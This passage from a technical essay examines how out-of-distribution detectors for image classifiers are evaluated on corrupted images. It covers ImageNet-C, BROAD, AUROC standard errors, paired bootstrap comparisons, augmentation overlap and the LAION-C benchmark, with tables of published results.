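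Post-hoc detectors have no brightened pictures from which to learn this rule. A detector trained on corrupted images could easily learn it, along with the mirrored flakes in the snow program. It would be useful to test such a detector on images brightened by a second program that multiplies pixel values. If the AUROC falls sharply, the detector had probably learned to recognize the first program.

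### Zoomed photographs and untrained networks

The ostrich that three newer detectors rated as less normal after a zoom was a single photograph. Yang and colleagues also have broader evidence that detectors respond to appearance. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 75% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs, which show unknown objects, and counted how many *correctly classified* photographs it flagged as well:

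| Detector | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% |

On clean photographs, ViM looks almost as good as softmax. On corrupted ones it flags 85% of the images that the classifier gets right.

Corrupted pictures may be easier to detect than unknown objects simply because they are further from the training data. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. They used a separate network to measure each picture's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, then compared pictures at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily than the unknown objects. For softmax, the difference was not statistically significant.

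Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so no image can be more out-of-distribution than another, and every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROCs were about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but at maximum corruption severity the detectors scored blurred photographs as abnormal and noisy ones as normal. The results were much the same with two other convolutional architectures.

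Contrast is a likely reason. Blur lowers contrast, which shrinks the outputs of an untrained network, while noise raises it and enlarges them. Part of a high AUROC on blur could therefore come from contrast alone. The results on noise are harder to dismiss, because the trained ResNet-50 reaches high AUROCs even though noise tends to shift the untrained networks' scores in the opposite direction.

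A detector that works on an untrained network can still be good at finding blurred pictures, but its AUROC is little evidence that it detects pictures unfamiliar to the classifier. Running each detector on a few randomly initialised copies of the network takes little effort, and the result belongs next to the main one.

### How much depends on the choice of photographs

BROAD's results have no error bars, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues call "irrelevant" because their evaluation has no random element. Repeating the calculation on the same files should give the same AUROC, but the photographs are a sample, and another 5,000 would give a slightly different one.

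Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper on AUROC also gives a formula for its standard error, the typical size of such a difference from the true value. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* corrupted and *n* clean images,

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*).

Q₁ is the chance that two random corrupted images both score above one random clean image, and Q₂ is the chance that one corrupted image scores above two clean ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). For an AUROC of 75%, these are 0.600 and 0.643. With 5,000 images in each set,

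SE² = (0.1875 + 4,999 × 0.0375 + 4,999 × 0.0804) / 25,000,000 = 0.0000236,

so the standard error is 0.49 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 74% to 76%.

The count of 5,000 is likely but unconfirmed. With the larger sets that BROAD may have used, the standard error would be smaller:

| Corrupted images | Clean images | Standard error at an AUROC of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.49 points |
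| 5,000 | 36,157 | 0.41 points |
| 50,000 | 36,157 | 0.16 points |

Comparing two detectors requires another step. Both run on the same photographs, so an unusually easy sample tends to raise both AUROCs. The more strongly their sampling errors correlate, the smaller the difference that chance can explain. For two detectors near 75%, with 5,000 images per set:

| Correlation between the errors of the two AUROCs | Difference needed to rule out chance (95% level) |
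|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 points |
| 0.5 | 0.95 points |
| 0.9 | 0.43 points |
| 0.99 | 0.13 points |

On brightness with the ResNet-50, DICE scores 76.16%, ASH 75.86%, energy 75.78% and the maximum logit 75.53%. The 0.08-point gap between ASH and energy is too small to distinguish from noise, even if their errors have a correlation of 0.99. DICE's 0.30-point lead over ASH might be real, but only if their errors correlate very strongly. Softmax, at 70.32%, is clearly worse than all four.

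Paired resampling, a form of the bootstrap, measures the uncertainty directly, without a guess about the correlation:

1. Draw photographs at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some photographs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Whenever a photograph comes up, include its clean and corrupted versions and the scores of both detectors. (If the clean and corrupted sets contain different photographs, resample each set separately.)
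3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, the choice of photographs probably doesn't explain the difference. For an average over the four corruptions, all four sets should contain the same photographs, because one that is difficult under snow may also be difficult under blur. Without this calculation, we can't tell whether the fast ensemble's lead of 0.2 points over DICE on that average is real.

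Comparing many detectors also makes some look better than others by chance. Seventeen detectors make 136 pairs. If all the detectors were equally good, about seven pairs would still differ significantly at the 95% level.

None of this covers the choice of network. BROAD uses one trained ResNet-50 and one ViT, and training the same architecture again gives different weights. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained a ResNet-50 five times, and its error on ImageNet-C varied by about 0.4 percentage points, or 0.7 with AugMix training. Detection scores could vary more, since ordinary training doesn't control them directly.

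### Four corruptions out of fifteen

The choice of corruptions probably affects the average score far more than the choice of photographs does. With the ResNet-50, energy scores about 20 points lower on brightness than on the other three corruptions. If the four were a random sample of all possible corruptions, energy's average of 91.1% would have a standard error of about five points, ten times the error from sampling photographs. They aren't a random sample, so five points is only a rough estimate.

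The obvious remedy is to test the other eleven corruptions, starting with the digital ones, because BROAD includes none of those. JPEG compression is especially informative, since a detector that reacts to mild compression may also be reacting to how the files were saved.

Mintun and colleagues point out that the four corruption types reserved for validation resemble the main fifteen too closely to show how a method handles something new. The four types are still useful for checking consistency, because a detector that finds Gaussian noise but misses speckle noise of similar strength has learned something very narrow.

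Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar as a harder check. They wrote 30 new corruptions, measured how each changed a network's features, and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. These include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, bright sparkles, and patterns of concentric waves. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with standard training makes about as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet-C. A detector that does well on both sets is much more likely to handle a corruption nobody anticipated.

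### Synthetic blur and real blur

Researchers disagree about whether synthetic corruptions predict behaviour on real photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 real blurry photographs and found that the training methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts, but it mostly tested natural shifts such as newly collected photographs and video frames, not blur.

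Mintun and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because robustness to a synthetic corruption carries over to real damage that looks like it, but probably not to other damage. They did not test this on real photographs. If they are right, defocus blur is a fairly good stand-in for a badly focused lens, but the brightness corruption is a poorer stand-in for overexposure.

All of this concerns the classifier's accuracy. Detection could transfer less well, because a detector may respond to details that don't affect the label. In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds grain, so an unfocused photograph usually keeps some fine grain. ImageNet-C's defocus blur is applied to a finished photograph and blurs the grain too, and a detector could react to that unnatural smoothness.

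If the same objects were photographed in and out of focus, a difference in the objects couldn't explain a high AUROC for blur. Ramos and colleagues did something similar for camera types, with 730 pairs of photographs that show the same scene from the same angle, one taken with a smartphone and one with an older digital camera. The same approach would work for overexposure, with only the exposure time changed.

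### Training on images that resemble the corruptions

Corrupted images can also resemble images the classifier was trained on. Developers often train on altered copies of each photograph, a technique called data augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the fifteen corruptions, but an augmentation with another name can produce almost the same picture.

Mintun and colleagues trained none of their networks on motion blur, but those trained with geometric changes handled it much better than the rest. The training procedure overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which makes the result look blurred.

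To measure such similarity, they describe each transformation *t* by the average change it makes to a network's features *h*:

*f*(*t*) = average over images *x* of [*h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*)].

The distance between a training method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average *f* to the *closest* of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They use the closest one because even a small share of similar training images can keep the error on a corruption low. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy.

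Across 512 combinations of augmentations on CIFAR-10, smaller distances went with fewer errors. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for twelve of the fifteen corruptions. Brightness was an exception, possibly because photographs already vary so much in brightness.

The gains shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. The figures below are ResNet-50 error rates:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Gain over ordinary training | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training |
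|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 3.1 | 55.7% | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 8.8 | 56.6% | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 8.9 | 52.4% | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 17.1 | 48.3% | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training photographs, and most of its benefit disappears on the new corruptions. AugMix, which mixes many kinds of change, keeps more than half of its benefit.

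A detection test on Gaussian noise would mean little for a network trained with Patch Gaussian, because its training data already includes noisy images. A low AUROC on that test might be appropriate. Anyone who reports a detection result should therefore list the classifier's augmentations and, ideally, test a second copy of the classifier trained without any that resemble the corruptions.

### LAION-C and training data from the web

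Networks trained on billions of web images have seen similar corruptions in training, which nobody planned and which would be hard to prevent. Li and colleagues argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for such networks. They support this with the blurred and noisy examples from LAION and two measurements.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages and the spread of the features in two sets of images. It is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, the proposed replacement for ImageNet-C. By this measure, ImageNet-C is closer to LAION than LAION-C is, but 40 is hard to interpret without the distance between LAION and *clean* ImageNet photographs.

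The other measurement, of difficulty, shows that modern networks do well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. This evidence is weaker, because a network could also do well on ImageNet-C by handling corruptions it has never seen.

LAION-C has six distortions, each at five strengths, which Li and colleagues designed to be too strange for the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
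- **Glitched** shifts horizontal pieces of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with squares, circles and stars, up to 1,000 of them.
- **Stickers** pastes on up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

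The dataset groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs of each. This makes it possible to test people, who could hardly choose among 1,000 labels. Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures, 11,400 in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would give 6% accuracy.

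| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA (the best network overall) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
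| **Average** | **47.0%** | **55.2%** | **67.5%** | **19.9%** |

EVA scores far higher than the best person on the last three distortions and lower on the first three. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" changes from row to row and is chosen from about six people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that networks may also succeed on the most heavily covered pictures by using bits of background.

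To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information, researchers trained a large ViT on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The gains on geometric shapes and stickers are less certain because the published accuracies before training are 64.4% and 24.6%, but the separate figures for the five strengths average about 12% and 45%.

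The networks that Li and colleagues tested average close to 60% accuracy or more on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy falls little as severity rises. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that Mintun and colleagues tested gets 41.9%. BROAD's case for detection is that robustness is difficult at severity 5. That case is therefore weaker for modern networks than for the ResNet-50.

### What exposure does to a detection test

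Exposure to these corruptions during training should lower the AUROC of detectors that rely on confidence. If a network classifies noisy photographs almost as accurately and confidently as clean ones, its softmax scores for the two sets will overlap, and the AUROC will approach 50%. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to catch mistakes, because the network makes few additional mistakes on the noisy photographs.

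Detectors that use features may behave quite differently. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, encoders trained on web images and text were among the most sensitive to compression and resizing, although the web is full of compressed and resized pictures. Training on such changes evidently doesn't make an encoder insensitive to them. A network trained on millions of grainy photographs may represent grain very clearly, and a Mahalanobis distance computed from clean ImageNet photographs could still flag grainy ones.

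Such a detector would be detecting a difference from its reference photographs, not input that is new to the network. Any report of a detection result for a web-trained model should therefore state both the pretraining data and the reference set. If the reference is clean ImageNet, ImageNet-C is still a valid test of whether a detector can tell corrupted photographs from clean ones, but it no longer tests the response to unfamiliar input.

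LAION-C could fill that gap, though not all of it suits a detection test. Its mosaic and sticker distortions contain pieces of other ImageNet photographs, so a detector might respond to the extra objects instead of the distortion. Its luminance checkerboard avoids this problem and leaves the object in place.
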